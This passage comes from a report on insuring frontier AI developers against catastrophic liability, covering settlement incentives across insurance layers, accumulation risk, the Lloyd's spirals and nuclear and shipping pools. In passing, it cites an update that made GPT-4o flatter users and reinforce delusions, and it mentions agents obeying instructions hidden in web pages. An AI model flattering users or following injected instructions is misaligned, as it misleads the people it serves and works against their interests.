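The developer and the primary insurers would each pay $100m under the settlement and cannot lose more than that at trial, so they would choose a trial even with a 90% chance of losing. The middle insurers would choose a trial if the chance of losing were below 50%, and the top insurers would always prefer to settle. For the four parties combined, settling is cheaper once the chance of losing passes 35%. Between 35% and 50%, everyone except the top insurers therefore prefers a trial even though it is more expensive for the group, and the top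 insurers may have no say because they would pay nothing towards the settlement.

The lead's duties at Lloyd's do not help here, because the primary lead must act in the best interests of the syndicates on its own layer, and those syndicates are better off going to trial.

Insurers that held the same percentage of every layer would settle. A 5% share of the whole tower would cost $12.5m in a settlement and $18m on average in a trial. These insurers would be slightly too willing to settle, because the developer would pay the first $100m of any settlement. They would settle whenever the chance of losing was above about 28%, although a trial costs less overall until that chance reaches 35%. The developer would still prefer a trial.

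The primary lead would need about 5.4% of each of the two upper layers, or $49m in total, to change its mind about this claim. A 2% share of each would not be enough. With the larger share, it would want to settle while its followers on the primary layer wanted a trial, and it might have to step aside because of the conflict of interest. The broker would need to get the primary followers' consent to this arrangement when they signed the slip.

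Defence costs and bad publicity might still persuade the parties to settle. A trial could expose the developer's safety record to weeks of hostile questions. The developer and the primary insurers would both prefer the settlement only if avoiding a trial were worth more than $60m to the developer and saved the insurers another $60m.

The top insurers could also pay the others to settle. The developer and the two lower layers would together want at least $150m to give up the trial, and the top insurers would save $200m, so both sides could gain from a deal. But because the top insurers owe nothing on a $350m loss, Lloyd's might well treat their contribution as an ex gratia payment, which would need the followers' agreement, and their reinsurers might refuse to reimburse it. The parties would also have to settle all this before the victims withdrew the offer.

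### The legal duty to settle

American courts have long dealt with a smaller version of this problem. An insurer with a $100,000 limit has little to lose by rejecting a $100,000 settlement, even if a jury might award $500,000. Courts describe such a refusal as gambling with the money of the policyholder or an excess insurer.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which many courts consult. Under its Restatement on liability insurance, an insurer should decide as a reasonable insurer would if it alone had to pay the whole judgment. The ALI Adviser's *The Insurer's Duty to Make Reasonable Settlement Decisions* sets out a draft of this rule, and Reed Smith's *The New Restatement of the Law of Liability Insurance* (2018) describes the same rule. In the example, an insurer that had to pay everything would settle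 for $350m to avoid an average cost of $400m.

The primary insurers would not have to pay more than their $100m limit, but they would have to offer it towards a reasonable settlement. The draft rule also applies where the policyholder negotiates the settlement and needs the insurer's consent. Under that wording, the middle insurers would have the same duty.

An insurer owes this duty to the policyholder, not to the insurers above it. Excess insurers can enforce it only through equitable subrogation, which lets an insurer that has paid a loss take over the policyholder's right to sue. Claims Journal's *Hawaii High Court Adopts Equitable Subrogation in the Primary/Excess Insurance Context* (2015) lists 26 states that allow such claims against primary insurers and six, including Delaware, that have rejected them. Hawaii's Supreme Court allowed these claims in 2015, even where the primary insurer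 had paid its full limit towards the eventual settlement, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Hawaii Supreme Court Holds a Primary Insurer Cannot Gamble* (2015).

Courts disagree about whether an excess insurer must wait for a trial judgment against the insured before it can sue the primary insurer for refusing to settle. Simpson Thacher's *Nevada Supreme Court Holds That Excess Insurer May Seek Equitable Subrogation* (2026) reports that Nevada's Supreme Court does not require one, so an excess insurer there can contribute to a settlement and then sue the primary insurer for having refused a cheaper one. California's appeal courts have ruled both ways. In *RLI v. CNA*, published by FindLaw, the court rejected an excess insurer's claim because the case had settled without a judgment. In a dispute between Ace and Fireman's Fund, another panel saw no good reason to require a judgment, according to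 Barnes & Thornburg's *California Court of Appeal Determines That Excess Insurer May Sue Primary Insurer*. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, so their excess insurers would have good reason to name a different state's law in the policy.

A more basic difficulty for the top insurers in the example is that they can take over only the developer's claim, and the developer wanted a trial. A Colorado appeals court held in 2018 that an excess insurer has no independent right to recover what it paid in a settlement, and must prove that the primary insurer acted in bad faith towards the policyholder (*Excess Insurer Standing in Shoes of Insured for Equitable Subrogation Claim*). Nevada's test also depends on whether the policyholder would have had a claim. If the developer had urged its insurers to fight, it could hardly complain that they did, so the top insurers would have no claim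 to take over.

This legal remedy therefore works best when the tower is too small to cover the possible judgment. If that judgment were $2bn, the developer would have to pay $1bn of it, or $400m on average after allowing for the chance of winning. It would insist on accepting the $350m settlement, and its insurers would risk a lawsuit if they refused. If the possible judgment were $1bn, the tower would cover everything above the retention, so the developer could risk a trial.

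### What the policies can add

A consent clause prevents the developer from settling with the insurers' money unless they agree. A cooperation clause requires it to share information with them and help with the case. Because the developer pays the first $100m, it would probably run its own defence, and its insurers would have a right to "associate" in it. Reed Smith explains that under the Restatement this right gives an insurer the information it reasonably needs to assess the claim and a chance to be consulted on major decisions. Few courts have considered the right in detail. Insurers in the top layers should ask for it in writing, starting when a claim could plausibly reach $500m, because the chance to settle will have gone by the time the lower layers have paid.

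Some professional liability policies also have a "hammer clause". If the policyholder rejects a settlement that the insurer recommends, the insurer will pay no more than the settlement would have cost it. In the example, the insurers would pay at most $250m. The developer would owe $750m if it lost, and its average cost of a trial would rise from $40m to $300m, so it would settle. A milder clause could divide the extra $650m between the developer and its insurers, but settling would be cheaper for the developer only if it had to bear at least 23% of that amount.

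However, the clause has no effect unless the insurers recommend the settlement, and the primary and middle insurers would not. The top insurers would need the right to trigger the clause themselves, perhaps after an independent lawyer had confirmed that the offer was reasonable.

### When the accident is still happening

Insurers usually learn of a liability claim after the damage is done, but a faulty AI model may still be serving millions of customers when the claim arrives. Trout and colleagues explain that someone must find out what is going wrong, isolate the system or return it to a safe version, and fix the fault before the harm grows. Cyber insurers already offer policyholders a 24-hour hotline and a panel of lawyers, who bring in technical investigators and publicists. Few firms can yet do the equivalent technical work for AI.

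With a frontier model, an outside firm could help diagnose the fault, but only the developer could withdraw the model everywhere, and it may not have enough reason to hurry. For example, suppose claims have reached $300m and grow by $10m for each day the model stays in use, while withdrawing it would cost the developer $5m a day in sales. If the developer has already used up its retention, its insurers would pay all the new claims for the next eighty days, until the total reached $1.1bn. A developer that cared about its reputation or its customers would act much sooner, but the policy should still require prompt withdrawal. The insurers could also offer to pay part of the lost sales, since even paying the full $5m a day would prevent $10m a day in claims.

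### Evidence that the developer holds

To judge whether the chance of losing a trial is 40% or 15%, the insurers need to know what went wrong, and most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. Trout and colleagues want policyholders to keep records of model versions, training data and the actions agents take. Investigators may have to run the same requests through the model alone to find out whether the model or a deployer's software caused a failure. They can do this only if the developer has kept the version that failed, so the policy should require the developer to keep it.

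Some evidence may lie elsewhere. An agent might have followed hidden instructions on a web page that has since changed, and deployers keep their own logs, which they may be reluctant to share with a company they are suing. Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance* envisages audit logs that prove what an AI system did and why. Logs are good evidence of what an agent did but weaker evidence of why. Examining the model's internal workings might help, though Trout and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are and that developers would worry about their trade secrets.

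The developer may also be reluctant to investigate closely. In *Rogue AI*, the law firm Hunton advises companies to treat their records of safeguards, monitoring and testing as exhibits for a future trial. A log that helps the insurers defend the case might also show that the developer's staff knew an update was dangerous, which could let the insurers refuse to pay. A developer would be more willing to share its records if the insurers had one team defend the case and another decide whether the policy covered it, and kept the two from exchanging documents.

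Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers make a detailed technical report a condition of any major settlement, because companies otherwise tend to hide findings that might prove negligence. The report would help other developers avoid the same accident. But it could also help many later claimants, so the insurers paying for it might prefer to delay it. If it appeared only after all the lawsuits had ended, it would probably describe a model no longer in use.

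Some uncertainty would remain even with good evidence. Hunton cites a survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. If distrust among jurors raised the chance of losing from 30% to 40%, the best decision for the tower as a whole would change from going to trial to settling, but the primary insurers would still want a trial.

### Thousands of claimants and conflicted insurers

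A single large lawsuit makes the primary insurers too reluctant to settle, but thousands of small claims could make them settle for too much. For example, 5,000 deployers might bring claims over one flaw, which the policies count as one event. If the primary lead approves settlements of $200,000 each with the first 1,000, those payments use up the retention and the primary layer. The other 4,000 will expect the same, bringing the total to $1bn. At $70,000 each, all 5,000 claims would cost $350m. The primary insurers lose $100m in both cases, so they gain nothing by bargaining hard, and they may want to pay quickly to save on legal fees. The insurers above them would then have to pay the remaining claims at a price they had no part in setting.

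The lead may also insure some of the deployers. If it paid their losses and then sued the developer to recover them, it would be on both sides of the case. If it had paid deployers $60m, it might recover more from a generous settlement than the $15.4m it would pay as the developer's insurer. At Lloyd's it would have to tell the other syndicates about the conflict and perhaps step aside. But three companies' models underlie most deployments, so the next syndicates in line could easily have the same conflict. The slip should require each candidate for lead to disclose its policies with large deployers before one is chosen.

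Even an insurer with no customers on the other side has to think about its other AI policies. If it covers several developers, a $350m settlement might encourage victims of other accidents to ask for similar sums, so the insurer may refuse an offer that is fair in this case. Or it might overpay to keep a court from setting a precedent. The Restatement draft rules out both motives because it expects a reasonable insurer to consider only the case before it, not the total cost of its claims. Such a motive would be hard to prove, since the insurer could almost always find a lawyer to say that the case was worth fighting or worth settling.

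### Who should decide instead

The three layers could set up a joint claims committee before the policy began, but the obvious voting rules would work badly. If votes were proportional to the amount of cover, the top layer would have 60% of the votes and would always settle. It would accept the $350m offer even if the chance of losing at trial were 5%, even though a trial would then cost only $50m on average. If each layer had one vote, the primary and middle layers would outvote the top layer and go to trial.

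Changing how the parties divide a settlement would help more than changing who votes. They could agree to share any settlement in the same proportions as they would share the judgment if they lost.

| Who pays | Settlement, ordinary terms | Settlement, shared like the judgment | Trial, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100m | $35m | $40m |
| Primary layer | $100m | $35m | $40m |
| Middle layer | $150m | $105m | $120m |
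| Top layer | – | $175m | $200m |

Every party now saves money by settling. More generally, they all prefer to settle whenever the offer is less than the average cost of a trial, and to go to trial otherwise. To divide the bill, they need to agree only on how large the judgment would be, not on the chance of losing.

The insurers would certainly argue about how much a court would award. If the top insurers could show that it would award $600m instead of $1bn, their share of the settlement would fall from $175m to $58m. An independent lawyer could fix the figure within, say, ten days of an offer. This would be a faster version of Lloyd's King's Counsel procedure, with the power to bind the insurers on all three layers. The top insurers would also charge more for cover that could pay on losses below $500m, though insurers on the lower layers should charge less.

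The formula also cuts the developer's payment to $35m, which gives the developer less reason to prevent accidents. The insurers could keep the developer's share at $100m and divide only the other $250m among themselves. They would then all want to settle, but the developer would again prefer a trial, so the insurers would also need a hammer clause.

Naming technical investigators in advance would be easier. At Lloyd's, the lead on a complex claim chooses outside experts after telling the second syndicate, so insurers on three layers could hire three teams and get conflicting accounts of the accident. The developer and all its insurers could instead name one firm in every policy and give it access to the logs and a preserved copy of the model within hours of an accident. A different firm from the one that tested the model beforehand would be preferable, because the testers, though they would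 know the model best, would be investigating their own mistakes. The primary insurers might still prefer a trial, but shared facts would make it harder for anyone to exaggerate the chance of winning.

When one event leads to thousands of claims, a separate claims facility would be better than leaving negotiations to the primary lead. The facility would pay all victims according to a published scale, using money from every layer, and its staff would work for neither the lead nor the deployers' insurers. People with the same losses would get the same amount, and the first settlements could not push up later ones. Victims could still reject the offer and sue. The facility would be expensive to set up, so the policies might require one only after 500 claims from the same event.

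The insurers would still have to agree how to fund the facility, and under the ordinary order of payment the primary insurers would have little interest in what the facility paid. The formula for sharing settlements would fix this too, so it is the most valuable of these changes, but it is also the hardest to negotiate. Primary insurers would gain from it in a case like this one but might lose in another, so they are unlikely to suggest it. The top insurers, who have $200m at stake in the trial, would have to ask for it before they signed, while the developer still needed their $600m.

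## Limiting what one failure can cost the market

The example developer's tower caps what each insurer can lose on that one company, but not what the insurer could lose on its other policies if the developer's model failed. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the danger that one cause will produce so many claims that an insurer goes bankrupt, even if it handles each claim well.

### Why sharing does not shrink the risk

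When fifty insurers share $1bn of cover, a loss that uses up the tower still costs them $1bn in total. Sharing makes the loss bearable because each insurer pays a small part of it and can expect most of its other policies to make money that year. Suppose four developers each buy $1bn of cover, and four insurers each take a quarter of every tower. If one developer has a disaster, each insurer pays $250m, whereas without sharing one insurer would have paid the full $1bn. But if the same flaw causes a disaster at all four developers, each insurer pays $1bn, the same as if each had insured one developer alone.

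A standard formula covers the cases in between. Suppose an insurer holds *n* equal risks. The yearly loss on each has a standard deviation of *s*, which measures how far the loss typically strays from its average. The correlation between any two losses is *r*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the total loss is *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss per risk:

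Variance of the average loss = *s*² × [(1 − *r*)/*n* + *r*]

Adding risks shrinks the first term in the brackets but leaves the second unchanged. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss.

| Correlation | 1 developer | 4 developers | 100 developers | No limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 | *s* | 0.50*s* | 0.10*s* | 0 |
| *r* = 0.1 | *s* | 0.57*s* | 0.33*s* | 0.32*s* |
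| *r* = 0.3 | *s* | 0.69*s* | 0.55*s* | 0.55*s* |
| *r* = 1 | *s* | *s* | *s* | *s* |

If *r* is 0.3, an insurer gets most of the available benefit from its first four developers. The formula suggests that insuring even a hundred would add little more, and there are far fewer frontier developers than that. A mutual owned by the developers would face the same limit.

Nobody has measured *r* for frontier developers. If each has a 2% yearly chance of a loss above $100m and the correlation between those events is 0.3, then in a year when one developer has such a loss, any other has a 31% chance of one too. The 0.3 is a guess, though a plausible one for companies that use similar methods and face the same attackers. Estimating *r* from everyday outages would probably give too low a figure, because routine faults strike different companies on different days.

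### Three hundred small policies

Suppose an insurer has $15m at stake on the example developer. Its other departments have sold cyber and E&O policies, with limits of $2m each, to 300 deployers of the developer's model. One failure of the model could cost the insurer $15m on the developer and $600m on the deployers, or $615m in total.

Refusing to insure the developer would reduce that total by only about 2%. An insurer that turns away every frontier developer can therefore still carry almost all of the risk through the policies it sells to deployers. If those policies don't mention AI, the insurer has charged nothing for that risk.

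A real failure would probably cost less than the maximum. If 40% of the deployers suffered losses and claimed half their limits on average, the insurer would pay them $120m. Adding its $15m line on the developer brings the total to $135m, nine times the exposure its AI underwriter knows about. The insurer could sue the developer to recover what it had paid the deployers, but many other insurers would be doing the same, and it would have to pay the deployers long before the courts decided.

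The developer also has reason to worry. If the insurer had only $500m of capital, a $615m loss could bankrupt it, and the other insurers on the slip would not make up its share. The developer's cover is therefore least reliable in a widespread failure of its own model, when it most needs the cover. The developer's broker could ask every insurer on the tower to state the most it could lose on all its policies from one such failure.

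### How losses came back to Lloyd's

Lloyd's learned about accumulation at great expense in the late 1980s. An insurer often buys excess-of-loss reinsurance, which pays the part of its loss above a retention, up to a limit. Reinsurers can buy the same kind of cover, called retrocession. Lloyd's syndicates sold it to one another, so a syndicate that passed on a loss could later become liable for part of it again.

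Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market* repeats an example with two insurers, A and B. Each keeps the first $1m of any loss and buys the next $9m of cover from the other. A then insures a risk for $3m, and the risk is a total loss. A keeps $1m and claims $2m from B. B keeps $1m and claims the other $1m from A. A has already used its retention on this loss, so it claims that $1m from B, which claims it back from A, and so on until A's reinsurance runs out.

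| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims it pays | $11m | $9m |
| Recovers from the other | $9m | $8m |
| Final loss | $2m | $1m |

A $3m loss has produced $20m of claims, and A has lost twice what it intended. The extra claims add no damage, but each one uses up reinsurance the insurer thought it could rely on.

Bain also models a larger market, starting with an ordinary subscription in which 200 insurers each cover $6m of the risk on an oil rig. Each keeps the first $1m of its loss and reinsures the rest, mostly with the others. A hundred outside reinsurers share in the lowest layers only. Fifty of the insurers buy reinsurance up to $5m, and the other 150 buy it up to $10m.

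| Insured loss | Total claims | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|
| $200m | $200m | The 200 insurers, $1m each |
| $300m | $600m | As above, plus $100m from the outsiders |
| $301m | Just over $1.3bn | As above, plus $1m from the fifty with less reinsurance |
| $550m | $2.3bn | As above, but the fifty have now paid an extra $250m |

Once the damage reaches $300m, another $1m adds about $700m of claims, because cover from outside the group has run out and the insurers can only claim on each other. Although the subscription divided the risk equally among 200 insurers, their reinsurance arrangements then leave the fifty with the least reinsurance to bear all of the next $250m.

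The explosion that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988 caused an insured loss of $1.4bn, the largest from a man-made disaster up to then, according to StrategicRisk's *Those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it*. Bain cites an estimate that it led to claims of about ten times the insured loss, and that Lloyd's bore 55% of the cost. Lloyd's also bore an estimated 36% of the losses from Hurricane Hugo in 1989, although a 1984 forecast had put its likely share of a major American storm at about 15%.

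Bad luck was part of the explanation. An actuary whom Bain cites put the chance of a year as bad as 1989 at one in 125. That explains the size of the losses but not Lloyd's share of them, which Bain blames on low retentions, a shortage of reinsurers outside London and underwriters who misjudged their worst possible loss. Some underwriters thought the highest layers almost free of risk and sold cover on them far too cheaply. In a spiral, though, claims reach those layers even after a moderate disaster. An underwriter who understood this could sell cover on a low layer, buy cheaper protection on a high one and keep the difference with little risk.

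Bain quotes an estimate that some of the syndicates involved lost about £3.5bn between 1989 and 1992. Lloyd's as a whole lost about £8bn between 1988 and 1992, according to FindLaw's *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal*, though that includes old asbestos and pollution claims. Much of the money came from "names", individual investors who backed the syndicates with their entire personal wealth. About 17,000 of them joined 30 legal actions, The Independent reported. In one case, according to i-law, a judge compared the reinsurance arrangements to "a multiple game of pass the parcel".

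Lloyd's responded with a plan called Reconstruction and Renewal, under which a new company, Equitas, reinsured the market's old liabilities. Lloyd's also began to admit corporate investors with limited liability. These reforms rescued the market and protected later investors, but they did not ban syndicates from reinsuring one another. Bell (2014), in *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral*, argues that any excess-of-loss reinsurance market can produce spirals as a side effect and that they could develop again. The court cases mostly concerned the duties of individual underwriters and agents, so judges never fully examined the risk that the spiral itself had added.

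A market for catastrophic AI liability could easily have the same weaknesses. Few reinsurers may be willing to accept the risk, so the insurers on the example tower might buy reinsurance from one another. An insurer on the primary layer could reinsure one on the top layer, believing that losses above $500m were too unlikely to matter. The lead could guard against this by asking every insurer on the slip to keep a fixed part of its line without reinsurance and to disclose who reinsures the rest.

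### What could make many AI policies pay at once

Trout and colleagues' list of six sources of accumulation closely resembles RAND's list of five mechanisms by which AI could cause losses across many kinds of policy. The last column of the table covers whether a deployer could protect itself by keeping a second company's model ready as a backup.

| Shared cause | Example | Would a backup model help? |
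|---|---|---|
| A change in the law | An appeal court makes all deployers liable for their agents' mistakes | No |
| A cloud company | A failure at one of the three firms that supply about 60% of computing services | Only if the backup runs on another cloud |
| A widely used application or tool | A flaw that exposed customer data through Salesforce's AI agents | No |
| A model provider | A faulty update, or the sudden withdrawal of a model | Yes, if the deployer notices in time |
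| A weakness common to all models | Hidden instructions that spread from one agent to the next | Probably not |
| Interactions between agents | Agents that react to one another and drive down a market | Probably not |

Insurers tend to focus on model providers because so many deployers depend on the same three. A faulty model can cause harm while it is still running. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, then withdrew it a week later when people found that it reinforced users' delusions. A deployer that thought its model was working normally would have had no reason to switch to a backup.

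Trout and colleagues also give some reasons for optimism. Each provider sells several kinds of model that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Companies patch and rebuild the technology quickly, so flaws have less time to cause harm unnoticed than asbestos did. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could affect every model, but none has yet caused a major loss. However, failures that arise from interactions between agents are the least understood, and Trout and colleagues doubt that more than fifty people study them full-time.

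CyberCube, a company that sells risk analysis to insurers, has produced its own scenarios. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, divides them into six families: legal disputes over how a model was built or what it produces, bad information, bad automated decisions, physical accidents, attacks that exploit AI, and failures in the AI supply chain. CyberCube has an interest in persuading insurers that they need new analysis, and the scenarios come without loss estimates. They are still a useful checklist for an underwriter working out which of the insurer's policies would pay in each case.

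The supply-chain family includes events in which nothing is wrong with the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, withdrew it after three days and released it again on 1 July, after weeks of negotiation with the federal government. Laux and colleagues call the withdrawal the first time the US government had directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. Few businesses can have come to depend on the model in three days. If it had been withdrawn after a year, all the businesses relying on it would have lost it at once and would have struggled to prove that the developer was at fault.

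Hurricane insurers know which houses are near the coast, and can balance policies in Florida with policies in Japan. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, thinks AI failures lack such clear boundaries (Insurance Business, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* adds that a storm has an outside trigger and a measurable strength, while a fault in a model may have neither. It found no publicly sold insurance product that covers losses accumulating across many policyholders from a failure at one model provider.

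An insurer would also struggle to map its exposure. According to Laux and colleagues, an outside scan may reveal that a company uses Claude, but it cannot easily show what for. A deployer whose model drafts emails might look the same as one whose model sends payments. Questionnaires help, but the answers go out of date quickly. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* reports Gallagher Re's finding that current methods of testing models do not measure whether failures would strike several policyholders at once.

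### What the regulator has tested

In May 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran a three-week stress test. It sent insurers news of imaginary disasters in stages and asked them to respond as if they were real. *Final inject completes the PRA DyGIST exercise* (Lister, 2026) lists a North Atlantic hurricane, an earthquake in the Pacific Northwest, a British windstorm, a supply-chain cyberattack and a fall in financial markets. None of these was a failure of an AI model, though the cyberattack was the closest.

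*Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the 25 insurers that took part in the stress test kept the capital they needed, but only by relying heavily on reinsurance and on support from their parent groups. The regulator also found weaknesses in cyber data, according to *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps* (Hughes, 2026). Both findings are discouraging for AI, because insurers have been collecting cyber data for decades but have hardly started on AI, and reinsurers would face claims from many insurers at once if a widely used model failed.

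The Bank of England says the participants represent more than 80% of the general insurance market that the regulator supervises. It planned to publish the test's findings only for the sector as a whole, which can reassure the public about insurers in general, but the example developer's broker could not use them to judge whether a particular follower would survive.

In October 2026 the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). For liability insurers, the most useful version would name a model, describe how it failed and have insurers estimate their losses under every kind of policy. Trout and colleagues want such scenarios to include the largest probable loss, the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years, and the reinsurance and capital that insurers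 would need. They also suggest that the US Federal Insurance Office, which gives insurers a terrorist attack to model each year, choose an attack that involves AI.

### What each control leaves uninsured

For now, insurers rely on low limits and excluding large failures at model providers. Trout and colleagues consider these measures reasonable for a young market but think insurers will have to outgrow them. Suppose the insurer in the example decides that no single failure should cost it more than $150m. The table compares its choices, assuming that every deployer would lose at least $2m.

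| Control | Most the insurer could lose | What it leaves uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| None | $615m | Nothing, if the insurer can pay |
| Cap of $150m on policies that depend on one model provider | $149m | 233 deployers, or $466m of cover |
| Exclusion of failures at the model provider | $15m | All 300 deployers' losses from such failures, or $600m |
| Limit of $450,000 per deployer for such failures | $150m | $1.55m for each deployer, or $465m in total |
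| Reporting of exposure across the market | $615m | Nothing directly |

With the cap, the insurer keeps its $15m line on the developer and has room for 67 deployers. The other 233 must find cover elsewhere for every kind of loss that those policies covered. Other insurers may have similar caps, which would fill quickly because three providers are behind most deployments. A cap by provider also doesn't limit the combined loss from a cause that providers share. If the insurer sold policies up to the cap for each of the three providers, an attack that worked on all their models could cost it $450m.

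The insurer could spread its customers more evenly across providers, without any deployer losing cover, by exchanging customers with its competitors. If it ended up with 100 deployers on each of three providers, a failure at the example developer would cost it $215m instead of $615m. The exchange would not reduce the total loss for all insurers, which can fall only if deployers use a wider range of models or keep backups that work. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that deployers can already arrange this through their own purchasing, without waiting for a regulator. An insurer could offer a discount to those that prove they have done so.

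The exclusion protects the insurer best, and Trout and colleagues recommend it for accumulation that insurers cannot yet price. But it gives the insurer a reason to blame the provider for any loss. If an agent obeyed instructions that a criminal had hidden in a web page, the insurer could blame a flaw in the model, while the deployer could blame its own settings for letting the agent make payments. Deployers whose insurers refused to pay would turn to the developer. If they recovered $600m from the example developer, it would pay $100m and its tower would pay $500m. Had the deployers' insurers paid the claims, they might have sued the developer for much of that money anyway, but under the exclusion the deployers would have to stay solvent without a payout until the case ended.

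A low limit on provider failures is probably a better compromise, because each deployer keeps its full $2m of cover for losses that affect it alone. The insurer could instead set one limit of $135m for all 300 deployers and divide the money in proportion to their losses. If a failure cost 100 deployers $1m each, the insurer would pay all $100m under the shared limit, but only $45m under individual limits of $450,000. But it could not safely pay anyone in full until it knew roughly how much everyone had lost, so it might pay a third of each claim at once and the rest later. Either kind of limit needs a clear definition of a single event.

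Without reporting, insurers choose their limits without knowing how much one failure could cost the whole market, though reporting does not limit that loss by itself. Trout and colleagues propose that the Council of Lloyd's track exposure to frontier AI across the whole market. If each of the twelve insurers on the example's primary layer also had $600m at stake on deployers, one failure could cost them up to $7.3bn together, even though the layer they share is only $100m. No single insurer can see that total. The reports would also need to cover reinsurance, because syndicates in the 1980s could not tell how often the same loss would return to them. They should count exposure by cloud company and common tool as well as by model.

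Insurers that discovered a $7.3bn exposure in the first reports might all add exclusions at the next renewal, and thousands of deployers would lose cover in the same few months. Lloyd's could reduce that danger by setting a limit for each syndicate and allowing two or three years to comply, though it might not want to wait that long when models are changing so quickly.

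## Pooling through insurers or a developers' mutual

Every American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents. Victims of a reactor accident could still claim on about $16bn, because insurers formed a separate pool for nuclear liability and Congress made reactor owners promise the rest. An insurer that keeps nuclear risk out of its other policies knows that its share of the pool is the most it could pay, so it avoids the hidden accumulation of risk across policies that worries AI insurers. Insurers are now starting to exclude generative AI too, but there is no similar pool to cover it.

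People use the word "pool" for several ways of sharing losses, and the nuclear power industry uses three of them. In an insurers' pool, many insurers each take a fixed share of every policy of one kind, and one organisation sets the price and handles claims for them all. On a subscription policy, by contrast, each insurer decides on each risk separately. A mutual belongs to its policyholders, who pay premiums in advance and may have to pay more after a bad year. Under an industry-wide promise, firms pay nothing until one of them has an accident, and then they all contribute.

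### How nuclear power pays for an accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when people generally assumed that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts.

| Damage to the public from one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500m | The site's private liability insurance |
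| Next $15.0bn | The owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158m for each reactor |
| Next $0.8bn | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
| Above about $16.3bn | Nobody, unless Congress votes for more money |

Only American Nuclear Insurers, the insurers' pool, sells the first $500m of cover. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1m for it in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is a rate on line of 0.22%, against 8.5% for the example developer's tower. Nuclear insurers have inspected sites for decades, and no accident has used up the primary layer.

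The $15bn is a promise by the owners to pay "retrospective premiums" after an accident, not money held in a fund. They have never had to pay. They would owe at most $24.7m a year for each reactor, or about $2.3bn in total, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The yearly limit protects the owners, but victims could have to wait for compensation.

In return for the cap, owners accept all liability to the public and give up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. But in May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether victims can win against a company that obeyed every federal safety rule. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) explains that the answer therefore still varies between regions.

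The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced the most claims so far. Insurers had $140m available. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and asked them to return any unspent money, and the families sent back several thousand dollars. Insurers also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families. They paid about $71m in total, and the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. An AI pool could copy the emergency payments, which reached people long before any court decided who was to blame.

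Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not pay for damage above it. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has cost more than $90bn in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8bn. Owners would contribute once for each damaged reactor, so they would owe almost $500m for every reactor they own. That would fall well short of the damages from Fukushima, but an owner with unlimited liability could pay only what it had, which for most owners would be much less than the $16bn limit for an accident at one reactor.

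The industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), insures the plants themselves, including the cost of cleaning up after an accident. Regulators have required at least $1.06bn of this cover at each site since Three Mile Island, and NEIL is the only insurer that provides it. AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances, reports that NEIL aims to be able to pay two losses at its full limit. NEIL can also charge each member ten times that member's annual premium, though it has never done so. Members need an investment-grade credit rating or must put up collateral, which gives NEIL some assurance that they would pay.

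NEIL's members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. The institute has a degree of power over utilities that few insurers have over their customers. Trout recounts that it once told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings the utility's managers had ignored, which led to the removal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer.

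### How shipowners share claims

Shipowners have pooled liability claims since 1899, when six British mutuals, known as protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, agreed to share their largest ones. Twelve clubs now belong to the International Group of P&I Clubs. The UK P&I Club (2025) sets out how they will divide a claim in the 2026/27 policy year.

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10m | The shipowner's own club |
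| $10m to $100m | All the clubs together |
| $100m to $2.35bn | Mainly commercial reinsurers, in three layers |
| $2.35bn to $3.35bn | Reinsurers, under a separate contract |

The clubs also own a captive, Hydra, which reinsures part of the shared claims. It keeps each club's money in a separate account, so one club's creditors cannot claim another club's money.

A club would be tempted to insure bad ships if its rivals paid for most of the damage, so the clubs made large claims expensive for the club that brought them. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 April 1999*, a club's share of the pool's costs depended equally on its claims, its tonnage and its premiums. A further adjustment charged more to clubs that had taken out more than they had put in. A club also paid a 20% penalty on the part of its claim between $20m and $30m. Three-quarters of the clubs could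 vote to deny the pool's benefits to any club whose rules or accounts they did not approve.

These formulas work because shipping regularly produces large claims. From 1985 to 1995, about twenty a year reached the pool, and one or two a year went on to the reinsurers. Shared claims in the 2024 policy year were $467m, the highest on record, according to Lockton's *P&I renewals*. For 2026/27, the clubs raised the reinsurance charge for container ships by 15% and cut it by 8% for oil tankers after comparing each ship type's recent losses. A developers' mutual might need decades to collect comparable claims data.

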